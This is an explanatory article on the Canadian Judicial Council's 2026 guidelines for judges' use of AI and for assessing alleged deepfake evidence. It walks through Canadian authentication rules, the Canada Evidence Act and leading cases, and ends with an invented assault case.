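# The Canadian Judicial Council's 2026 guidance on AI in courts and on digital evidence

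## The two documents and the rules of evidence behind them

On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, the body of chief justices that oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, released two advisory documents about artificial intelligence (AI) in the courts. The second edition of its *Guidelines for the Use of AI in Canadian Courts* (the AI-use guidelines) covers the tools that judges and courts use in their own work. A new document, *Guidance for Canadian Judges on Evaluating Digital Media Evidence* (the evidence guidance), covers recordings, images and other digital material that the parties to a case put before a judge.

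*Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the Council's stated aim for the AI-use guidelines is to encourage judges to use AI in the administration of justice in ways that fit judicial principles. Its stated aim for the evidence guidance is to help judges when someone alleges or suspects that AI made or altered a piece of evidence.

Some of this encouragement was already in the first edition, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024). That edition set out to raise awareness of the risks and to stop judges from delegating decisions to software, but it also favoured "safe, effective and appropriate uses". The 2026 guidance changes the order of emphasis. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former commercial litigator whose organisation tracks court cases containing citations invented by AI, told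 Mach that the shift is significant because the tools could help courts work more efficiently.

### The Council and the reach of its advice

Parliament created the Canadian Judicial Council in 1971. The Council says it has 44 members and is chaired by Richard Wagner, the Chief Justice of Canada. Its members are the chief justices and associate chief justices of the federal courts and of the superior courts, the senior trial and appeal courts of each province and territory. The Council puts the number of federally appointed judges at more than 1,100.

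Many Canadian judges fall outside the Council's remit. The Department of Justice Canada's *The Judiciary* explains that provincial and territorial governments appoint the judges of the provincial and territorial courts, and that each province or territory has its own judicial council for them. This matters for digital evidence because provincial courts try many criminal cases. Two of the rulings that the Council cites in the evidence guidance come from the Ontario Court of Justice, a provincial court whose judges do not answer to the Council. Those judges can draw on the guidance, although it was not issued to them.

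The Council can investigate complaints about the judges it covers and, where it finds serious misconduct, recommend to the Minister of Justice that a judge be removed from office. The minister may then ask both houses of Parliament to approve the removal. But the Council's power extends to the conduct of judges "and not the decisions", according to its *What is expected of us*, so an appeal court, rather than the Council, would deal with a poor ruling on a doubtful video.

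Both documents are advisory. The lawyer Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, points out that the evidence guidance creates no new law and does not bind courtroom procedure; the Council's purpose is to explain how existing principles apply now that convincing fake footage is cheap to make. A party who loses at trial therefore has to show on appeal that the judge got the statute or the case law wrong, not merely that the judge skipped one of the Council's checklists. The Council's earlier guidelines on judges' use of social media were also advisory. Schmitz (2024), in *Canadian Judicial Council rolls out new advisory guidelines for federal judges*, explained that they were not a binding code of conduct.

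Such advice can still have an effect. Mach reports that several courts have said the 2024 edition shaped how their judges approach generative AI. The Council already expects some technical competence from judges. The Logic reported that the Council's revised *Ethical Principles for Judges* included a new line on staying proficient with technology relevant to judicial duties.

### Generative AI, hallucinations and deepfakes

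Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns in its training data, the large body of existing material its developers fed into it. Felsky and Eltis list ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the prominent examples. These programs write by predicting, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. They can do this very well and still produce something untrue, because a likely sentence isn't necessarily true.

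A hallucination is false content that generative AI presents as fact. Courts worry most about citations to nonexistent cases. These citations include plausible parties, a year and a court, so a reader can detect them only by looking up each case.

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered so that it passes for a genuine record. It might depict a real person saying something they never said, or an event that never took place. Akhlaghi (2025) notes in *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* that courts have long dealt with fabricated evidence. But a convincing fake used to take skill and equipment, and with AI it takes very little of either.

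Hallucinations matter mainly for the AI-use guidelines, since a judge who relies on AI for research may encounter one. The evidence guidance is mainly about deepfakes, and readers need some knowledge of evidence law to understand it.

### Four questions about one video clip

Suppose a woman finds her parked car dented one morning. Her doorbell camera recorded a white van reversing into the car the evening before and driving away. The Crown (the prosecution in Canada) charges the neighbour who owns the van with failing to stop after an accident, and offers the video as evidence at trial.

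*Authentication* means giving evidence that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Here the Crown says that the clip is a recording from this doorbell on that evening. The car's owner can supply the evidence herself by testifying that she recognises her driveway and downloaded the clip from the camera's app.

*Admissibility* is whether the court may consider the clip at all. The clip has to be authenticated and relevant, and it can't fall under a rule that excludes certain kinds of evidence. If the microphone caught a passer-by shouting the neighbour's name, the defence could object that the shout is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. The judge might then admit the video without the sound.

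*Reliability* is whether the court can reasonably depend on the clip for the Crown's purpose in offering it. For example, a grainy clip shot at dusk may be dependable proof that a white van hit the car but very poor proof of who was driving.

*Weight* is how much the clip counts given the rest of the evidence. If the neighbour produces a garage invoice showing that the van was in for repairs that evening, the judge may discount the clip or doubt the invoice instead.

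If admissibility is disputed, the judge settles it in a voir dire, a hearing held within the trial for that purpose. The trier of fact, meaning the jury or a judge sitting alone, decides weight at the end of the trial. So if the neighbour says that the clip is a deepfake, the judge does not have to decide whether that is true before admitting the clip. The owner's testimony is some evidence that the clip is genuine, and that is usually enough to admit it.

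### How little it takes to authenticate something

The common law, the body of rules judges have built up through their decisions, requires "some evidence" to authenticate a document. The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal gave the leading modern statement of this test in *R. v. Hirsch* (2017), in a passage that a Provincial Court of Nova Scotia judge quoted at length in *R. v. Moser* (2025). A lawyer can show the document to a witness, who gives some basis for identifying it, and the evidence can be direct or circumstantial. The Saskatchewan court said authentication is "not an onerous requirement".

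Under an older rule about letters, a reply that responded to what a letter said was evidence that the person the letter was addressed to had sent the reply. According to CAN-TECH Law, the Ontario Court of Appeal saw no reason in *R. v. C.B.* to treat texts and emails differently. If someone sends a message to an address they link with a particular person and gets a reply that fits the message, that is some evidence that the person wrote the reply.

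*Social Media Evidence in Canada Part 2* (Gorman, 2021) describes *R. v. Martin*, a 2021 decision of the Court of Appeal for Newfoundland and Labrador that shows how little evidence authentication requires. The Crown had six screenshots of what looked like Facebook posts showing the accused with a prohibited firearm. An anonymous source had sent them to the police. Officers recognised the man and his apartment, but whoever took the screenshots did not testify. The trial judge excluded the screenshots and acquitted the accused. The appeal court held that this was a mistake because the law requires only evidence "capable of supporting" a finding of authenticity, which is much less than conclusive proof.

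Gorman, himself a provincial court judge, justifies such a low bar by the fact that authentication is only a threshold question and by the nature of modern communications. The first reason seems stronger. If judges demanded full proof that every text message was genuine before anyone could refer to it, they would have to try much of the case twice, and parties could easily keep out genuine evidence by falsely claiming it was fake. But under the low bar, a competent forgery will usually be admitted too if a witness vouches for it.

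Courts describe the standard slightly differently. In the New Brunswick Court of Appeal's *Richardson v. R* (2020), Justice LaVigne wrote that the party offering an electronic document must meet the statutory requirements on a balance of probabilities (more likely than not). The court in *Martin* held that the section on authentication imposes no particular standard. Both courts call the bar low, so the difference will seldom decide a case, but it could matter when the only support for a disputed recording comes from one witness with a stake in the outcome.

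### Sections 31.1 to 31.8 of the Canada Evidence Act

The *Canada Evidence Act* sets out these rules for criminal trials and other proceedings under federal law. Parliament added the provisions on electronic documents in 2000, drawing on a 1998 model statute from the Uniform Law Conference of Canada. Several provincial acts are based on the same model, so similar rules apply to a family dispute in Ontario.

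The definitions come last, in section 31.8, and are very broad. An electronic document is data that a computer system or similar device has recorded or stored and that a person or machine can read or perceive. Printouts and screen displays count too. Emails, Facebook posts, digital photographs and the doorbell clip all qualify.

Under section 31.1, whoever wants to use the document has the burden of proving its authenticity with "evidence capable of supporting a finding" that it is what that party says it is. According to *Hirsch*, this codifies the common-law test.

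Section 31.2 adds a second requirement, the best-evidence rule. For paper, the rule required a party to produce the original if possible, because alterations are easier to spot on an original than on a copy. That makes little sense for a computer file, which may exist in many identical copies. Parliament therefore lets a party meet the rule by proving the *integrity* of the system that recorded or stored the document. A printout can also meet the rule if people have consistently relied on it as a record of the information in it.

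Proving that a computer system has integrity sounds as if it would take an engineer. Usually it does not, because under section 31.3 the court presumes integrity, absent evidence to the contrary, in any of these situations:

- The party offers evidence from which a court could find that the device was working properly at the relevant times, or that any fault left the document unaffected, and there is no other reasonable ground for doubting the system. The car's owner could say that her doorbell had been recording normally all week.
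- The opposing side recorded or stored the document. If the police found the clip on the neighbour's own dashboard camera, the neighbour would be poorly placed to complain about the camera.
- An outsider to the case recorded or stored the document in the ordinary course of business, and not under the control of the party offering it. Security footage from a shop across the road would fit.

Courts rely mostly on the working-device route, which can also support admission when a trial judge relied on the wrong route. *Presumption of integrity created for electronic documents system*, in Law Times, summarises a drug case in which the trial judge admitted data from a Samsung phone under the opposing-party route. The Crown conceded on appeal that this was wrong, but the data still met the best-evidence rule because the phone counted as a properly operating system.

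Section 31.4 lets the federal cabinet make regulations creating presumptions for documents with secure electronic signatures. Section 31.5 allows evidence about an organisation's record-keeping standards and practices. Section 31.6 lets a party prove many of these matters by affidavit, a sworn written statement. The other side has a right to cross-examine the person who swore it if that person is an adverse party or under an adverse party's control, and otherwise needs the court's permission. Section 31.7 leaves every other rule of admissibility in place, including the hearsay rule.

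*Richardson* shows how the whole scheme applies to imperfect evidence. The accused was a former youth pastor on trial for sexual offences against a boy in 2003 and 2004. The Crown wanted to use his instant messages to a teenager named Jamieson, who had saved them on his computer in 2004. A friend of Jamieson's emailed the file to herself without his knowledge and later forwarded it to a woman at the church. More than a decade later, that woman printed it for the police, and the court received photocopies. No witness could swear that every word matched the original.

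The New Brunswick court rejected the objections. Jamieson had testified that his computer was new and in good order and that he believed the exhibits were accurate. The others recognised what they had seen on their own screens. The messages had been saved, sent and opened, which was evidence that the machines worked. Because the statute deals with the underlying data, it did not matter that a printout had been photocopied. The Crown did not need an expert because ordinary users can explain how everyday messaging works.

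This scheme does not test whether a recording's content is genuine, a gap that is easy to miss when the dispute is about old chat logs. As the New Brunswick Court of Appeal put it, "The focus is on the system's integrity, not that of the document." A phone in perfect order will store a deepfake as faithfully as a real recording, so proof that the phone was working does not show whether the events in the clip happened. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports litigators' concern that the rules are falling behind.

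Judges have disagreed about what the presumption is for. In *R. v. Durocher* (2019), the Saskatchewan Court of Appeal described it as offering some assurance that neither a technical fault nor human interference had changed the document. Gorman suggests "just the opposite", that the presumption removes the chance to argue about interference when the judge is deciding admissibility. Gorman's view is the stronger one for the working-device route, at least where the challenger has only suspicion. Under *Hirsch*, a challenge to integrity must wait until the best-evidence stage, after authentication. The presumption then defeats the challenge unless there is actual evidence to support it. In *Martin* the accused offered none, so the court admitted the screenshots.

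Gorman also objects that the presumption shifts the burden of proof from the Crown to the accused. It does so only for system integrity. The Crown must still offer evidence of authenticity under section 31.1 and prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt on the evidence the judge admits.

### Past the threshold

A court can find a document authentic and still exclude it. In *Moser*, a sexual assault case, the Crown had Snapchat records from the company that runs the service. The judge found them authentic on modest evidence: the police had sent their request to the company's address for law enforcement, an officer had a screenshot of the portal used, and the records named the right account. But the Crown also needed to have the records admitted as business records under another section of the Act, and it relied on affidavits from two company employees to do so. Each employee swore that a file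 was attached, but neither had attached it. The Provincial Court of Nova Scotia ruled the file inadmissible because nothing showed that either employee had looked at the file the police received.

A court can also admit evidence that it has found to be fake. CAN-TECH Law's *How Deep is Your Fake?* (2021) describes *Lenihan v. Shankar*, an Ontario custody dispute in which a mother offered emails that she said the father had written. Justice McGee found that the emails were fake, partly because they had the mother's spelling and turns of phrase, but admitted them as evidence of her efforts to damage the father's character.

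Courts admit most disputed messages, though, and the hard part is deciding how much weight to give them. The Ontario Court of Appeal's decision in *R. v. Aslami* (2021) is the standard warning about weighing them badly. As Cook (2021) reports in *Potentially fake app messages result in appeal from firebombing conviction*, someone had thrown a firebomb into a house, and the Crown's case against Aslami depended heavily on messages that his ex-wife and her new partner said he had sent. The defence argued that the two of them had written some or all of the messages to frame him.

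Each set of messages had a weakness. The ordinary texts came from a number registered to somebody else. The ex-wife had saved it in her phone under a name she said was Aslami's, but she had several entries under that name with different numbers. The most incriminating messages came through an app called TextNow. The police could not extract them from the phone, so they had only screenshots, which did not show exactly when each message was sent. The only link between Aslami and the Facebook messages was the new partner's belief that he wrote them.

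The trial judge had filled the gaps by comparing tone, grammar and spelling across the messages, and concluded that one man had written them all. The appeal court called this a "flawed and unreliable foundation". Misspellings and an angry tone are common in texts. Inferring that the sender must be Aslami because the sender knew about the firebombing assumed what was in dispute. The court ordered a new trial on all charges. Justice Nordheimer wrote that there are "entirely too many ways" to make electronic evidence look like something it is not, and that trial judges need to be rigorous about both its reliability and its probative value, meaning how far it tends to prove the point.

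This warning is compatible with the presumption of integrity, although Gorman complains that it ignores the presumption. Parliament created the presumption for the purposes of the best-evidence rule, which governs whether a document is admitted. The presumption does not determine how much a judge should believe the document afterwards, and it was on this second question that the trial judge in *Aslami* erred.

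The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* cites *Aslami* for the view that some kinds of digital evidence may need an expert to authenticate them, while the court in *Richardson* accepted ordinary witnesses. Familiarity with the technology explains part of the difference, since the court in *Richardson* also said an expert may be necessary when an application's workings go beyond what an everyday user would understand. The stage of the trial also explains part of it. The Crown in *Aslami* got its TextNow screenshots before the judge without calling anyone to explain whether a user could change the name, number or date on a message, but it lost the conviction because, without that explanation, the judge had no sound way to tell how far to trust the screenshots.

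## What the Council tells judges to ask about recordings and images

The evidence guidance gives judges a set of questions to ask about a disputed exhibit, like the screenshots in *Aslami*. Lee points out that criminal courts already have the tools for this: authentication, reliability, weight, cross-examination, and chain of custody (the record of who held an item before trial and what they did with it).

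The Council thinks existing evidence law is enough if judges apply it with care. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee, however, is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, as Wilbur reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026). Past experience gives the Council's view some support, since CAN-TECH Law in 2021 described Canadian judges and parties as coping "mostly successfully" with faked and misused electronic evidence. But nobody knows how many fakes judges missed, and forgers had much weaker tools in 2021.

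### Fakes offered as genuine, and genuine recordings called fake

The Council warns judges against accepting a fabricated recording as genuine, and against rejecting a genuine recording because someone has called it a fake. It calls a false claim of fakery the "deepfake defence" or the "liar's dividend". Such claims get easier to make as more people learn that deepfakes exist. The litigator Emily Hazlett told Mach that, of the two problems, Canadian courts have so far mostly seen false claims of fakery, and mostly in criminal cases.

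If judges demanded much more proof before believing any video, they would catch more fakes, but they would also help guilty people who had been caught on camera. The Council therefore tells judges to decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting it merely because the technology exists nor dismissing it out of hand. According to Lee, a challenge needs support of its own, such as unexplained edits, gaps in the file's history, a missing original, or a reason someone might have had to fabricate the item.

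Asking a challenger for evidence of tampering is sensible, although it can be hard on someone who really is the victim of a fake. Signs of editing are in the file, and the file's history is on other people's phones and accounts, so the person shown in the video may have nothing to offer at first except a denial. In a criminal trial, an accused who testifies "I was not there" has given evidence, and the Crown must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so the accused does not have to prove that the video is fake. A bare denial is worth less in a civil case, where the judge asks only which account is more probable. In either kind of case, asking for evidence of tampering is fair only if the challenger gets a proper chance to examine the file.

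### *R. v. Medow* and *R. v. Cheng*

The Council illustrates its approach with two 2025 decisions of the Ontario Court of Justice. CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026) sets out the facts of *R. v. Medow*. During a traffic stop, a police officer had an encounter with the accused, who was not the motorist. The Crown charged him with offences including impersonating a police officer, obstructing an officer, and assaulting an officer causing bodily harm. The officer's body-worn and in-car cameras both recorded the whole encounter. At trial the accused suggested that someone had digitally altered the footage, or that it was a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

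The International Bar Association reports that Justice Brock Jones took judicial notice of the "widespread proliferation" of AI that can produce realistic deepfake videos, which means that he accepted it as a fact without requiring the defence to prove it. But he declined to infer that anyone had altered this footage to incriminate the accused. He also cautioned that, as fakes become more convincing, courts must make sure that the voir dire on authentication "is not rendered meaningless".

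The Council relies on *Medow* to say that deepfake technology is real and improving, but that an unsupported claim of manipulation still fails. That was fairly easy to say in *Medow* because two cameras had recorded the same events, and a forger would have had to alter both recordings consistently. The case is a weaker guide to a single clip of unknown origin.

In *R. v. Cheng* the court agreed that because electronic records can be manipulated, a judge must consider carefully how much weight to give exhibits. Despite the apparent conflict, this is consistent with *Medow* if the mere possibility of manipulation is a reason to examine an exhibit closely, but becomes a reason to doubt it only when the examination reveals a problem or nobody can account for where the exhibit came from.

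### An unaltered file can have false content

Lee reports that the Council tells judges to treat authentication, reliability and weight as separate questions. Two trial judges in earlier cases conflated them. The judge in *Martin* excluded screenshots that met the low threshold for authentication, and the judge in *Aslami* relied too heavily on messages that had met it.

The Council also distinguishes between challenging a file and challenging what it shows. System logs, storage records and metadata (information stored with a file, such as when it was made and on what device) can help show that nobody changed the file after it was saved, but not that its content was real. Suppose someone generates a fake video, plays it on a good monitor and films the monitor with a phone. The phone will save the fake scene in a real camera file with the correct date and no record of changes.

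An altered file can still show what took place, for example when a person has trimmed a video or shrunk it to fit in an email. In *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), the Alberta Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the Crown must prove both that a video accurately depicts the facts and that nobody has altered it. So when there is evidence of alteration, judges should also ask whether the change affected anything that matters to the case.

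The Council adds that judges should not treat the routine use of a system as proof of authenticity. Someone can still alter footage afterwards, even if the camera worked perfectly. This advice addresses a common complaint about the *Canada Evidence Act*. Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in electronic evidence, told Mach that the Act presumes electronic evidence to be authentic and accurate if a properly working system stored it. She said the court's first question is "is it technically a photograph?"

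Friedman's description goes further than the statute, because the presumption covers only the integrity of the system. But she may well be right about what happens in practice, since a busy judge can easily infer from a working phone that the video is real. The Council is telling judges not to make that inference. It cannot tell them to ignore the statute, though, so the extra care will mostly affect how much weight they give a clip and seldom whether they admit it.

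### Who vouches for the recording

Lee considers the Council's advice about witnesses among its most practical. Digital evidence reaches the court through a witness or through a procedure set by statute, such as an affidavit. The judge should ask who is offering the item and who is prepared to say that it shows what happened. Whoever attests to it takes responsibility for their account of how they obtained, downloaded and kept it, whether anyone altered it, and whether it accurately shows events.

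One person seldom knows all of that. A shop manager may know how the security system stores its footage but have been at home during the robbery, while a customer who saw the robbery may know nothing about the storage. The judge can combine their evidence if someone covers each disputed point.

The Council warns judges to listen for careful, qualified wording, such as "I received this video from another person" or "I have no reason ...". A witness can truthfully say both without knowing how the video was made. A person who knows nothing about a video's origin will naturally have no reason to doubt it, so the second statement is a weaker endorsement than it sounds. The affidavits in *Moser*, the Snapchat case, had a similar weakness.

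An item can be admissible even if no witness can authenticate it, but the Council says the lack of such a witness can reduce the item's weight and justify a closer look at its source. Lee, who writes for people facing charges and their lawyers, calls this part of the guidance a roadmap for cross-examination.

The person who vouches for a recording need not be the person who made it. The Iowa decision in *State v. Amyda* is a strong example, though it does not bind Canadian courts. As Brown recounts in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (2026), a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She could not remember the events, and the police never found the device or established the video's history. But she recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the Iowa Supreme Court held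 that this was enough to authenticate the video. Defence counsel had pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

The result seems right on those facts, but this kind of recognition will probably become weaker evidence over time. It is persuasive because a forger would have had to know what the room and the tattoo looked like. Someone with a few photographs of both could now give them to an image generator, so a judge should also ask who had access to such photographs.

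### Acknowledged AI evidence

Mach reports that the guidance includes checklists for acknowledged, unacknowledged and indirect AI evidence. Some of these terms also appear in the work of Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo and Osgoode Hall Law School. In Canadian Lawyer's *Professor Maura Grossman on how courts can confront AI-generated evidence* (2026), Grossman distinguishes acknowledged material, where all parties agree that someone used an AI system, from unacknowledged material, where they dispute whether a recording is genuine.

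An expert who analyses data with AI-assisted software, or a witness who has run a photograph through an enhancement tool and says so, is offering acknowledged AI evidence. Nobody is hiding anything, so the main concern is reliability. The Council suggests that judges reason as they would about expert evidence, and Lee gives the questions:

- Do people in the field accept the tool?
- Can someone explain its method and test it?
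- Does anyone know its error rates?
- Did a human oversee its use?
- Can the witness explain how the AI shaped the result?

Canadian judges have handled expert evidence in a similar way for decades. AI Justice Atlas' *Canada* (2026) notes that judges may sometimes apply the criteria from *R. v. Mohan*, the Supreme Court of Canada's 1994 decision on expert opinion, to AI-generated material. Under *Mohan*, expert evidence must be relevant and necessary, come from a properly qualified expert, and not be barred by another exclusionary rule.

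Probabilistic genotyping is a good test of the Council's questions. The software estimates how strongly a DNA sample, often a mixture from several people, points to a particular person, and AI Justice Atlas reports that Canadian prosecutors have used it. If an analyst testifies that the software produced a very large number in the Crown's favour, but cannot say what assumptions went into it or how often the software gets similar samples wrong, the defence has nothing to cross-examine on. Strong qualifications in genetics would not fix this, because the opinion comes largely from the software.

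### Unacknowledged AI evidence

When a party offers AI-made or AI-altered material as an authentic record, the main concern is authenticity. A judge will rarely know at the outset that AI made or altered an item. The suspicion arises because someone alleges it or because something about the item looks odd. So in practice, the questions about where a recording came from, who has held it and who vouches for it apply to any recording whose authenticity is seriously disputed, including the many that will turn out to be genuine.

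The Council cautions judges against relying on their own eyes to tell whether a video is real. It cites *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, in which a California court found that videos appeared to be AI-generated, but the flaws that reveal a deepfake today may not appear in those made with the next generation of tools. The Council is almost as cautious about commercial detectors, which may be useful for screening but which it does not consider reliable enough to settle whether an item is real, particularly with high-quality video. A party that relies on a detector should call an expert to explain its method and error rates. *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) reports that Grossman, who is helping to build a free detector for courts, has tried it in two real situations, and both times its algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful.

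If neither close inspection nor software can establish whether an item is genuine, the judge has to rely on its history and on the other evidence in the case. This is why the Council emphasizes witnesses and original files so heavily. Its approach is also most vulnerable here, because a careful forger can supply a plausible history along with the fake, and a witness willing to lie about it.

### Indirect AI evidence

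The Council separately groups documents that AI helped someone prepare, such as affidavits, witness statements, expert reports and chronologies. Each document is still the evidence of the person who adopts it, and the AI output is not itself the exhibit, so the main concern is accountability. Lee reports that judges should ask whether that person reviewed the document, can explain the factual basis for each statement, and can separate personal knowledge from what the software wrote. They should also ask whether the use of AI has made cross-examination harder.

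Police work may supply many examples. AI Justice Atlas notes that police in New Brunswick reportedly use AI to write reports from body-camera recordings. Such a report might include the sentence "the suspect reached towards his waistband", and the officer might read it, find nothing wrong and sign. If defence counsel asks at trial a year later whether the officer saw that movement or read about it in the draft, the officer may no longer know. The recording can help if it shows the movement clearly, but if it doesn't, the court may have a program's interpretation presented as an eyewitness account.

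Checking a document against its sources can address much of this concern. In *Breton v. Ministry of Health and Social Services*, Quebec's access-to-information commission acknowledged that AI-generated evidence can mislead but admitted certain AI-generated documents. According to the International Bar Association, the commission relied on corroborating source documents, the documents' probative value and the flexible evidence rules of administrative law. A criminal court has less flexibility, but it could ask for the same kind of corroboration.

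These questions are useful only if someone knows that AI was involved. The Federal Court and the courts of Manitoba and Yukon require lawyers to disclose their use of AI in submissions, while Alberta's courts do not. It is hard to tell from a signed affidavit who or what drafted it, so a judge or opposing lawyer may have to ask.

### Enhanced recordings and identification software

For enhanced audio or video, the Council tells judges to ask whether the original is available. They should then ask whether the enhancement only made the recording clearer or reconstructed missing information, and whether it could have changed words, a speaker's characteristics, faces or other important details.

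The difference between clarifying and reconstructing is partly technical. Brightening a dark video changes the values of pixels that the camera recorded. An AI upscaler, a program that turns a small or blurry image into a larger, sharper one, adds new pixels, which it predicts from patterns in the images it was trained on. If a licence plate is only a few pixels high in the original, the upscaler may still produce crisp letters and numbers, some of which may be guesses. The finished picture doesn't show which parts are guesses, so the judge needs the original for comparison.

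Police, like private parties, will have to answer these questions. AI Justice Atlas reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, uses AI to help classify and edit photographs and videos for evidence.

For facial or voice recognition, the Council tells judges to ask for evidence of reliability, the technology's known limitations and biases, and independent validation, meaning tests by someone other than the seller. Even a system with a low error rate can produce many false matches when it searches a large database. If a facial recognition system wrongly reports a match in one of every 100,000 comparisons, police who compare a suspect's picture with two million photographs should expect about 20 false matches, even if the real offender is not among the photographs. Such a match may be a good investigative lead, but by itself it is poor proof of identity.

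Bias matters because a tool can be accurate for one group of people and inaccurate for another. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a related problem: the federal prison service had used psychological and actuarial risk assessments on Indigenous prisoners without research to confirm that the tools worked for them. The court held that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. That duty comes from prison law and does not apply to evidence at trial, but a judge who hears that a recognition system performed well in testing has the same reason to ask who it was tested on.

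### What to tell a jury

Technology can seem more precise than it is, and the Council treats this as a risk of unfair prejudice. It suggests that judges consider a limiting instruction, which tells jurors how they may and may not use an item. A judge can also allow an item only as a demonstration. For example, an AI-made animation of a car crash might help jurors follow an engineer's testimony without being evidence that the crash happened that way. Canadian judges also have a general power to exclude evidence when its prejudicial effect outweighs its probative value.

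The Cyberjustice Laboratory, a research centre at the Université de Montréal, gives several reasons to worry about jurors. People remember audiovisual material far more vividly than text, and jurors may confuse a fabricated video with a real memory. They may also trust technology too much because it seems modern and authoritative. Courts have begun to consider jury instructions that address AI directly, and the drafts emphasise reliability, bias and verification.

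If the effect on memory is strong, an instruction warning jurors about a video may come too late, because they have already watched it. The judge has more control at the voir dire, which takes place without the jury. Justice Jones's concern about keeping that hearing meaningful is therefore especially important in jury trials.

The Council also mentions the "CSI effect" (named after the television series), in which people assume that the Crown has the most advanced forensic tools and has used them. A juror who hears nothing about deepfake testing might assume that the police tested the video and that it passed. A judge could tell the jury not to assume this.

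Most Canadian criminal trials have no jury, and nobody instructs a judge who sits alone. That judge may watch a disputed video during the voir dire, exclude it, and then have to decide the case without considering it. The guidance is the closest thing these judges have to a jury instruction on AI.

### Original files and penalties

The Council encourages early disclosure and the preservation of native-format files where the parties can reasonably expect a dispute about authenticity. A native-format file is one kept in the form the device or program first saved it in. Screenshots, printouts and screen recordings leave out much of what an examiner would look for, including the original metadata and traces of editing.

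In criminal cases, the Crown has a constitutional duty to disclose all relevant information to the defence. AI Justice Atlas traces this duty to *R. v. Stinchcombe*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision. But the Crown can disclose only what the investigation collected. If the police accept a copy of a video from a witness and do not ask for the phone, the original may be lost when the witness replaces the phone. A request to preserve files fills this gap, but it has to come within days or weeks to be of much use.

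Early disclosure is fair to both sides. It gives a person who says evidence is fake the means to support the claim. It also makes the claim easier to assess, since a party that has had the original file for months and found nothing wrong with it has less excuse for raising a vague suspicion at trial. But the International Bar Association notes that challenging authenticity can be expensive and time-consuming, and a native file is of limited use to an accused who cannot pay anyone to examine it.

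The Council considers existing powers sufficient to deal with people who knowingly submit fabricated evidence. Lee lists sanctions, contempt, abuse of process, and charges of perjury or obstruction. A civil court may be able to end the case by ruling against the party responsible, as the California court did in *Mendones*. A witness who swears that a video is authentic, knowing it is fake, risks prosecution for perjury.

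These powers are severe enough that harsher penalties would probably add little. But courts can use them only if someone discovers the fake and then shows that the person who submitted it knew it was fake. A witness who passes on a deepfake in good faith has not committed perjury, but the damage to the other side may be just as great.

### The American bench cards

The National Center for State Courts, a US non-profit that supports state courts, has published bench cards on AI-generated evidence. A bench card is a short reference sheet that a judge can use during a hearing. The International Bar Association describes the cards as a way to help judges and court staff ask the right questions when they suspect unacknowledged AI use. The basic questions on the cards are where the item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it, and whether other evidence supports it.

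The Council asks for all of this too, so the two bodies largely agree on how to investigate a suspicious recording. The Council explains more about how the answers matter legally. A judge with only the card might learn that nobody knows who made a video and be unsure what to do next. Under the guidance, the judge would consider whether there is still some evidence of authenticity, probably admit the video if there is, and then give it less weight. The Council also asks about AI-drafted affidavits, which can be a problem even when nobody suspects a fake. The card's advantage is that a judge can get through it in a few minutes while the witness is still in the room.

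Neither document raises the threshold for admission. The American threshold can be about as low as the Canadian one. In *Amyda*, the Iowa court required only enough evidence to support a finding that the video was what the prosecution claimed.

### A forwarded video of an assault

An invented case shows how the questions work together. Amir says a man punched him outside a restaurant late one night. An unknown bystander filmed twenty seconds of the attack on a phone and sent the video to Dana. Dana forwarded it to Marc, who forwarded it to Amir's sister Leila, and she took it to the police. The attacker in the video looks like Cole, a former colleague of Marc's. The Crown charges Cole with assault and calls Leila to present the video. Cole says it is a deepfake.

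The judge first considers who vouches for the video. Leila testifies that Marc sent it to her and that she has no reason to doubt it. This is the hedged wording the Council warns about. She can prove how she got the file and that her phone was working, which helps with the best-evidence rule. But she knows nothing about what happened outside the restaurant.

Amir recognises the street and his own jacket, and he testifies that the video shows the punch as he remembers it. That is some evidence of authenticity, so the judge will probably admit the video even though the bystander has never come forward. If Amir had a concussion and remembered nothing, he could still recognise the street and the jacket, much as the woman in *Amyda* recognised her bedroom. The judge would probably still admit the video, but there would be less evidence that it was authentic.

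Cole claims that the video is fake. If his lawyer argues only that anyone can make such a video now, the claim should fail, as it did in *Medow*. Suppose instead that Cole testifies that he was at home, that his phone's location records agree, and that he and Marc had fallen out over money. Suppose also that Marc has hours of footage of Cole from a training course they once filmed together. There would then be evidence that Marc had a motive to fake the video and the material needed to do it. The judge should take the claim seriously and closely examine how the video reached the court.

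Leila's copy has almost no metadata. This looks like one of the gaps that can support a challenge, but messaging apps commonly compress videos and remove metadata, so a genuine video forwarded twice might have the same gap. The gap's significance depends on whether it has an ordinary explanation. Compression also means Leila's file may not match Dana's exactly, even if nobody has tampered with either.

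Dana's phone is much more useful. If it shows that the video arrived eight minutes after the first emergency call, then Marc did not fake it, since Dana had it before he did. The bystander would also have had very little time to make a convincing fake. If Dana has deleted the conversation and the video can be traced only as far as Marc, its only known source has a grudge against the accused.

The judge also has to be clear about what the other evidence confirms. Amir has a bruise on his left cheek, where the punch lands in the video, and a waiter heard the fight. This shows that someone attacked Amir, which Cole may not dispute. If Marc took a real video of the attack and replaced the attacker's face with Cole's, the street, the jacket, the punch and the bruise would all be genuine. Only evidence about the attacker's identity would address the claim, such as Amir's recognition of Cole or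 restaurant camera footage of Cole arriving that evening.

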